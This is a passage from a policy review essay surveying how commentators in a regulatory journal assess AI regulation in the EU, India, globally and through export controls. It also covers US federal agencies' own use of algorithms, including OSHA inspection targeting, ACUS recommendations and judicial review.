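The Act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials like those Frazier recommends for the United States, but the European version offers companies less. The Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), by Gukal, explains that authorities cannot fine a participant that follows their guidance in good faith. The company can also use its trial records as evidence of compliance, but it remains liable for any harm to third parties. Ahern (2025), a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, adds that the sandbox cannot relax legal rules or give a company the presumption that its system complies. Companies can get that presumption by following official technical standards, without showing a regulator their unfinished product.

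Supporters point to Britain's sandbox for financial technology, whose participants raised significantly more capital than comparable companies. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, observes that such evidence doesn't show whether the participants' innovations benefited anyone else, or whether regulation improved. Investors may treat admission as a seal of approval. The critics in Gukal's account have a similar fear, that sandboxes create a false appearance of oversight. They also doubt that small companies have the lawyers to take part, even though entry is free for them.

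When negotiators agreed on the amendment in May 2026, only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox. The deadline for having one has moved from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, four months before the first high-risk duties begin. The amendment also allows the AI Office to open a sandbox for the whole EU. It lets more companies test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, which gives them another reason not to join one. Gukal leaves the question open. National authorities must report to the AI Office each year on incidents as well as successes, and these reports should eventually provide better evidence than British fundraising figures.

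### India's missing law

India has no general AI law. A government department proposed giving AI companies blanket access to publicly available copyrighted work in return for a payment set by law. Sumit Jain, who directs a centre for competition law, and Abha Yadav, a law professor in Delhi, respond in the Review's *Why India Needs a Concrete AI Policy Framework* (February 2026) that copyright is only one of the problems. They doubt that AI companies should get such broad permission while the business case for AI is still developing. They also want a national framework that covers privacy, surveillance, jobs and competition. They note that India has no mandatory standard for testing whether data are biased and that its laws do not clearly say who is liable when AI causes harm.

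The essay makes a good case that the gaps exist but spends little time on whether one law should fill them. The authors concede that India has only recently begun enforcing its data protection act, so nobody yet knows what it leaves uncovered. They also do not answer the government's argument, described in the Law School Policy Review (2026), that a statute written now could be "half-baked" and discourage experiment. India's official guidelines are non-binding and rely on existing law with targeted amendments, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation in India*.

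Since then, individual regulators have been the first to act. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that in June 2026 India's central bank told banks to assess their exposure to cyber risks from the most advanced AI and published draft guidance on the models that banks use. The government may also be starting to agree with Jain and Yadav. BasisPoint Insight's *India's AI Reckoning*, which cites their essay, links to a newspaper report that the IT ministry thinks the time is right for a dedicated law.

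### A world regulator for AI

José Ignacio Hernández, a Venezuelan professor of administrative law, has the most ambitious proposal. In the Review's *A Global Administrative Law for an Era of AI* (March 2024), he takes up a call by the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel for an international AI agency and asks what law it would need. He proposes three steps:

1. Scholars and officials compare national legal systems and collect the principles they share, such as transparency, due process and the duty to give reasons.
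2. Governments and civil society cooperate through non-binding guidelines.
3. Governments create a global agency that can make rules and decide cases.

Hernández admits that the third step is the hardest. International bodies rest on treaties that national governments must carry out, and some governments are too weak to do so. He cites the pandemic as proof of how fragile such cooperation is. That example weakens the case for his plan, because governments that would not give up control during a pandemic have little reason to do so for AI, and he does not suggest one.

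The second step has made some progress. The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a roadmap for the Dialogue. But Rondeaux (2026), in *AI Has a New Global Referee*, stresses that the whole effort is still at an early stage. Tiedrich has the more modest aim of making national rules compatible enough for responsible AI products to cross borders, which would not require any government to hand over power.

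### Export controls as AI regulation

A country can also try to control AI abroad by restricting what its own companies sell. In *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025), Flatley describes a Biden Administration rule from January 2025 that let American companies export advanced AI chips but barred sales to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule exempted allies from limits on quantity. Flatley contrasts this approach with the AI Act, which regulates types of use and does not single out countries.

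The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but the essay, published four months later, treats the rule as current. Flatley's broader point still holds, because Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the controls now also cover AI models. At the same time, the Trump Administration has begun to promote exports, and Tiedrich mentions a federal programme to help American companies sell AI technology abroad.

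Flatley thinks export controls bring the United States closer to a government-led approach like China's. That overstates what controls on chips can do. They determine who may buy the hardware, and an approved buyer can use it to run a discriminatory hiring tool or a dangerous model. Controls on models can intrude more on American companies, and Lawfare warns of a policy that would bar noncitizen engineers from the most advanced work. It also points out that no export list affects the industries where China leads, such as rare earths, of which China refines roughly 90 percent.

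### Which countries are missing?

The Review's comparisons of national approaches rely on broad labels. Tiedrich contrasts a prescriptive EU with a deregulatory United States, and Rangone calls the EU rights-driven, the United States market-driven and China state-driven. The labels for the EU and the United States fit less well now that the EU has postponed its main AI requirements and American states have passed their own AI laws.

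None of these pieces tests the third. Flatley includes a short passage on China's control of information and support for domestic companies, Rangone mentions China only briefly, and the Tiedrich interview leaves it out. Yet China had binding rules for generative AI in force by August 2023, a year before the AI Act. Lawfare criticises a belief common in Washington that China is unwilling or unable to regulate its AI industry, and these essays contain little to correct it. They also don't examine the laws of Japan, South Korea or Brazil, and they mention Britain mainly for its financial sandbox.

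## What do its writers say about government agencies using AI?

The Review's essays on agencies' own use of AI go back to December 2016, when it was still called RegBlog. They form a more continuous argument than its essays on regulating companies, largely because Coglianese has kept returning to the subject for almost a decade.

### The first essays

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, wrote a four-part series that ran from 19 to 22 December 2016, beginning with *Machines as Bureaucrats* (2016). The series grew out of a speech at the Penn Program on Regulation's annual dinner, according to the Review's *Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative State* (2016). Coglianese and Lehr's *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* (2017), a separate essay published on 22 May 2017, is much more optimistic than Cuéllar's series.

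By 2016, agencies had already automated more of their work than most readers probably knew. In the Review's *The Surprising Use of Automation by Regulatory Agencies* (2016), Cuéllar described software that the Department of Veterans Affairs introduced in 2013 for disability claims. It reportedly took over from human raters the job of rating each veteran's disability, from zero to 100 percent, and used only the symptoms the veteran had reported on a questionnaire. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), under pressure to test more than 80,000 chemicals, was turning to computer models because animal tests are slow and expensive.

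Cuéllar calls reliance on computer programs to make government decisions "cyberdelegation". The Review's *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks* (2016) gives four reasons for caution. First, somebody has to tell the program what to maximise, and people who agree that food should be safe at a reasonable cost may still disagree about the details. Second, a program may filter out human habits worth keeping, such as paying special attention to one person's story. Third, hackers may attack it. Fourth, if it can't give reasons that people understand, they can't debate those reasons, so public deliberation suffers.

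He also warned that cyberdelegation is hard to undo, because an agency that relies on software may lose the staff who could do the work without it, and regaining that expertise will be expensive.

### Does existing law allow machine decisions?

Coglianese and David Lehr, then a research affiliate at the Program, thought that American law could accommodate machine decisions without much change. Their essay considers four legal objections:

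- Government may not delegate lawmaking power to private parties. But an algorithm has no interests of its own, and officials must give it a clear goal, which should satisfy the courts' requirement of an "intelligible principle".
- Due process requires fair procedures. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, judges weigh the risk of error, what the person stands to lose and the cost to the government. Algorithms can reduce both errors and costs.
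- The Constitution forbids federal agencies to discriminate. Coglianese and Lehr think that agencies could probably still include traits such as race in the data, and that courts will seldom be able to infer a discriminatory motive from an opaque algorithm.
- Agencies must give reasons. They can disclose the goal they set and show that the algorithm serves it, even if they cannot show what causes what.

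The point about discrimination is not very reassuring, since the difficulty of proving a motive helps the agency and not the person it treated unfairly. The arguments about delegation and reasons assume that an agency has trained an algorithm for one task, with a goal that officials chose. That describes the machine learning of 2017 well, but an official who asks ChatGPT a question has only written a prompt for a model that a company trained for general use.

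Coglianese and Lehr added that officials should keep ways to engage with the public empathically. Coglianese developed this idea in *Empathy in an Automated State* (2022) and the Review's *Building Empathy Into an Automated State* (2024). He observes that the *Mathews* test gives almost no weight to listening and concern. If a computer decides who gets disability benefits, he suggests, courts could require the agency to offer claimants human contact and help. He calls this a right to human empathy and prefers it to a right to a human decision, which would also preserve human errors. He does not say in his essay whether the official offering help could change the computer's decision, and an official without that power would be little help to someone the computer had wrongly refused.

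Three months later, the Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) discussed a 2020 article by University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq. Huq argues that people should have a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Officials are often opaque and biased too, and stop people on the street or reject appeals without giving reasons. Facing a hurried official who may dislike you can also be more humiliating than receiving an impersonal decision from a machine. Coglianese agrees and predicts that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions.

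In his March 2026 essay for the Review, *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, Coglianese sounds more worried. He asked ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its limit on ozone in the air, and it confidently recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. He says the EPA could not lawfully rely on that answer alone. If a tool does the same job thousands of times, an agency can validate it by counting its mistakes. But the EPA essentially sets one national limit per pollutant, so there is no track record to check. Officials would still have to study the health evidence, compare alternatives and explain their choice.

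Coglianese's legal view has not changed much. He still sees nothing inherently unlawful in using AI, even for policy decisions, as long as the agency validates the tool and remains responsible. He now also argues that deliberately refusing to use a tool that has proved better than people would almost certainly be arbitrary and capricious, though the essay cites no court decision holding this. His new caution is about general-purpose models, which the 2017 argument did not cover. He does not say how much of a long policy analysis officials must do or check themselves, now that AI agents can draft one.

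### Choosing which workplaces to inspect

The best evidence in the Review that AI could improve an agency's work comes from workplace safety. According to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners cover about 8 million workplaces and visit less than 1 percent of them. They tend to choose workplaces with bad injury records. In February 2024, the economists Matthew Johnson and David Levine and the business professor Michael Toffel argued in the Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that OSHA could use machine learning to choose better.

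In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used data from an OSHA programme that targeted dangerous workplaces but assigned some inspections at random. An agency normally inspects the worst places, so a simple comparison would make inspections look useless or even harmful. Random assignment made the inspected and uninspected workplaces alike. The researchers found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9 percent, which implies about 27 serious injuries per workplace without an inspection. In their earlier study of California workplaces, random inspections had cut injury rates by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent.

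The researchers then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA would have prevented if it had chosen differently with the same budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warehouse will have 40 serious injuries over five years and an inspection would prevent one of them, while a foundry will have 25 and an inspection would prevent five. OSHA would inspect the warehouse if it chose by total injuries, but inspecting the foundry would prevent four more. The study found that choosing by injuries prevented could have averted up to twice as many injuries. That would have meant up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade studied and nearly $1 billion in benefits to society, or roughly $60,000 per injury.

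OSHA could have prevented nearly as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where the algorithm predicted the most injuries. This seems the better choice for an agency that has to defend its decisions. A prediction of many injuries is easy to explain, and OSHA can later check whether they happened, but nobody can observe how many injuries a particular inspection prevented. Choosing by injuries prevented would also skip dangerous employers who ignore inspectors, and employers might learn that ignoring inspectors keeps them away.

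These gains are estimates of what OSHA could have achieved, and the essay reports no trial of either method. The estimates also come from a programme aimed at dangerous workplaces, so they may not apply to the millions of other workplaces. Even so, because the programme used random assignment, the evidence is much stronger than any in the Review's essays on proof drills or private governance.

### What ACUS recommends

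In December 2024, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) adopted recommendations on agencies' use of algorithms in enforcement, such as in deciding where to send inspectors. The Review's *Toward a More Accessible and Accountable Administrative State* (2025) introduced a series on these and two other sets of recommendations. Kazia Nowacki, ACUS's deputy research director, covers the AI recommendations in the Review's *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement* (2025). Nowacki thinks the tools are most useful for slow work such as combing through large records and flagging cases for a person to review. The risks include hidden biases, poor oversight and staff who trust the software too much.

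The essay describes the recommendations only in general terms. The full text, ACUS's *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), asks agencies to:

- consider in advance whether officials will be able to understand and explain a tool's output, and whether the tool will take over decisions that belong to people;
- check the quality of the data and train the staff who use the tool;
- tell a company when a tool gave the agency "a meaningful basis" for acting during an investigation or inspection;
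- list the tools on the agency's website, with the sources of their data;
- give people a way to complain and have mistakes corrected.

This is sensible advice, but it does not specify how accurate a tool must be. The word "meaningful" could also let agencies avoid disclosure. If software ranks 5,000 factories and an inspector picks from the top 200, the agency could say the inspector made the real decision.

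### From Biden's directives to Trump's

ACUS built partly on Executive Order 14,110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. By then a federal inventory listed more than 700 nonmilitary uses of AI. In the Review's *A People-and-Processes Approach to AI Governance*, Coglianese welcomed the order as management-based regulation applied to the government itself. About half of the order's section on agencies covered hiring and training people who understand AI. The rest required most agencies to appoint a chief AI officer, create a governance board and follow minimum risk practices. The White House budget office proposed the details in a draft memo. Before using an AI tool, an agency would have to document its purpose, benefits and risks and, if the tool affected people's rights, test whether it harmed some demographic groups more than others.

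President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His own order made American dominance in AI the priority, and in April 2025 the budget office issued two new memos. They replaced Biden's rules but kept the AI officers, the boards, and the requirements to test and monitor risky tools, now labeled "high-impact". They dropped the explicit requirement to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. Nowacki notes that the new memos still include a promise of strong safeguards for civil rights and privacy. Agencies must also still publish inventories of their AI uses, a requirement from Trump's first term.

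The EPA's inventory shows how much the new system depends on each agency's own judgement. The agency classifies only one AI tool already in use as high-impact, according to The National Law Review. The EPA trained it on past compliance records to help choose which large producers of hazardous waste to inspect. Such records can skew an algorithm's results, since a site may look clean only because nobody inspected it. The OSHA researchers could avoid this problem because OSHA had assigned some inspections at random. The EPA also plans to use AI to search documents, photos and videos for violations of its lead-paint rules and to draft enforcement actions.

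Coglianese called the provisions on hiring and training the "bedrock" of Biden's order. The new memos keep much of the order's policy on officers, governance boards and testing, but the boards cannot do much without staff who can tell whether a tool works.

### Is the government automating too fast?

In *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation*, which the Review published in May 2025, Michael Karanicolas responds to Elon Musk's claim that AI could painlessly take over the work of a huge share of federal employees. Karanicolas, a law professor at Dalhousie University in Canada, predicts that the Trump Administration's "mad rush" will fail. He does not oppose AI in government, and he wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), the report behind recommendations by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). A draft for ACUS (2024)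 welcomes creative approaches to public services but warns of harm to public trust, due process and agencies' expertise.

Coglianese's 2026 essay gives the example of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), led by Musk, whose staff used a language model to find contracts at veterans' hospitals that were not "directly supporting patient care". The tool apparently marked contracts for critical safety equipment for cancellation. It had the text of the contracts but little information about how a hospital works. The DOGE employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend acting on its output.

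Coglianese recommends validating the tool first. DOGE could have tested it on a few hundred contracts that hospital managers had already reviewed, and the mistakes would probably have shown up within days. He also expects courts to stop agencies from relying on untested answers. That may be too hopeful here, because disputes over cancelled federal contracts usually go through a separate legal process, and patients are not parties to the contracts.

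Karanicolas's objection is much stronger against using AI to replace staff than against using it to help them. The OSHA algorithm only identifies where inspectors should go, so it would prevent no injuries without them. When Johnson and his co-authors wrote their essay, Republicans had recently proposed cutting OSHA's budget by 15 percent. An agency that used better targeting to justify such a cut could easily lose the benefit of that targeting.

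### Can judges review a decision made with AI?

*Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000* (2023), an article in a Georgetown law journal, argues that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the main law on how federal agencies make decisions, is poorly suited to AI. Judges check an agency's reasons. They can read a human hearing officer's reasoning and look for mistakes, but many AI systems are too opaque for them to do the same.

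Courts also rarely ask how officials reached a decision. They presume that officials did their job properly, and the Supreme Court said in a case on stockyard rates that courts should not examine an official's "mental processes". An official could therefore approve an AI recommendation without understanding it and sign a well-written explanation afterwards. In the Review's *Deciding Whether Software Will Eat the Bureaucracy* (2016), Cuéllar suggested relaxing this presumption so that courts could check whether officials understood the tool's risks. He also wanted courts to compare an agency's explanation with the method it used. For example, an agency might announce a fixed level of suspicion for freezing a group's assets while its algorithm kept changing that level as new data came in.

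Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, expects courts to demand information about how an agency's AI works and how accurate it is. The Review's *Robots Reviewing Agency Rules* (2021), a staff synopsis of her work on AI that looks for outdated rules, says that she would also put the AI itself through notice and comment. She concedes that such systems are hard to explain clearly. A former federal commissioner quoted by Government Executive (2025) raised another likely challenge, over who influenced the model and whether an industry paid for it.

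Coglianese points out that an agency issuing a new rule must publish its evidence and reasoning, which a judge can assess regardless of who wrote the first draft. He quotes an older court decision on computer modelling that required "ultimate responsibility" to stay with the agency.

His reply works less well for individual claims. If an agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a year, and a new tool gets 6 percent wrong where officials got 10 percent wrong, 4,000 fewer people would get a wrong decision. That is a strong reason to adopt the tool, but 6,000 people would still get a wrong decision, and the error rate does not show which ones. Huq writes that these people are due a better machine, and not necessarily a human review. But a person who can't pay this month's rent can't wait until next year for a better machine and needs somebody to correct the decision now.

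Some agencies' automated systems have already gone badly wrong. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes benefit systems in which programmers had entered the rules wrongly. The systems cut people's benefits without explanation, violating due process, and kept no records showing why. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, reports problems with automated decisions in Arkansas, Idaho, Texas, Michigan and Wisconsin. Coglianese argues only for well-tested systems, so these cases don't refute him, but they show how often governments skip the testing. An agency could reduce the harm by recording the data and rule behind each decision and having a person review appeals.

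### Would automation make government less democratic?

Cuéllar worried most about deliberation. Agencies are supposed to exchange reasons with the public, and he thought software could hide political choices inside technical ones. If a program selects which foreign food plants to inspect, importers and consumers will want to know why, and there may be no explanation they can understand. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, adds that the correlations AI finds are often unintuitive as well as opaque, which threatens the principle that government should judge people individually.

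Coglianese takes nearly the opposite view in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), arguing that responsible use of machine learning might make agencies more expert and more accountable to voters. Officials would have to state a goal precisely enough for a computer to follow, and the public could then debate it. This is plausible for OSHA, which could openly choose between finding the most injuries and preventing the most, but less so when an agency asks a general-purpose model for advice, because the official may never state a goal.

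Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, sees a chance to use AI to help outsiders scrutinise agencies. He argues that agencies have grown more sophisticated since 1887 to keep up with technology, which has made them harder for courts and Congress to understand. Courts responded by adding procedures, which slowed agencies down without giving the public real control. AI could help generalists follow what agencies are doing, but only if they can get the records. In June 2025 the nonprofit Democracy Forward had to sue for documents on how the Trump Administration was using AI, including whether it was using it to rewrite or repeal regulations.
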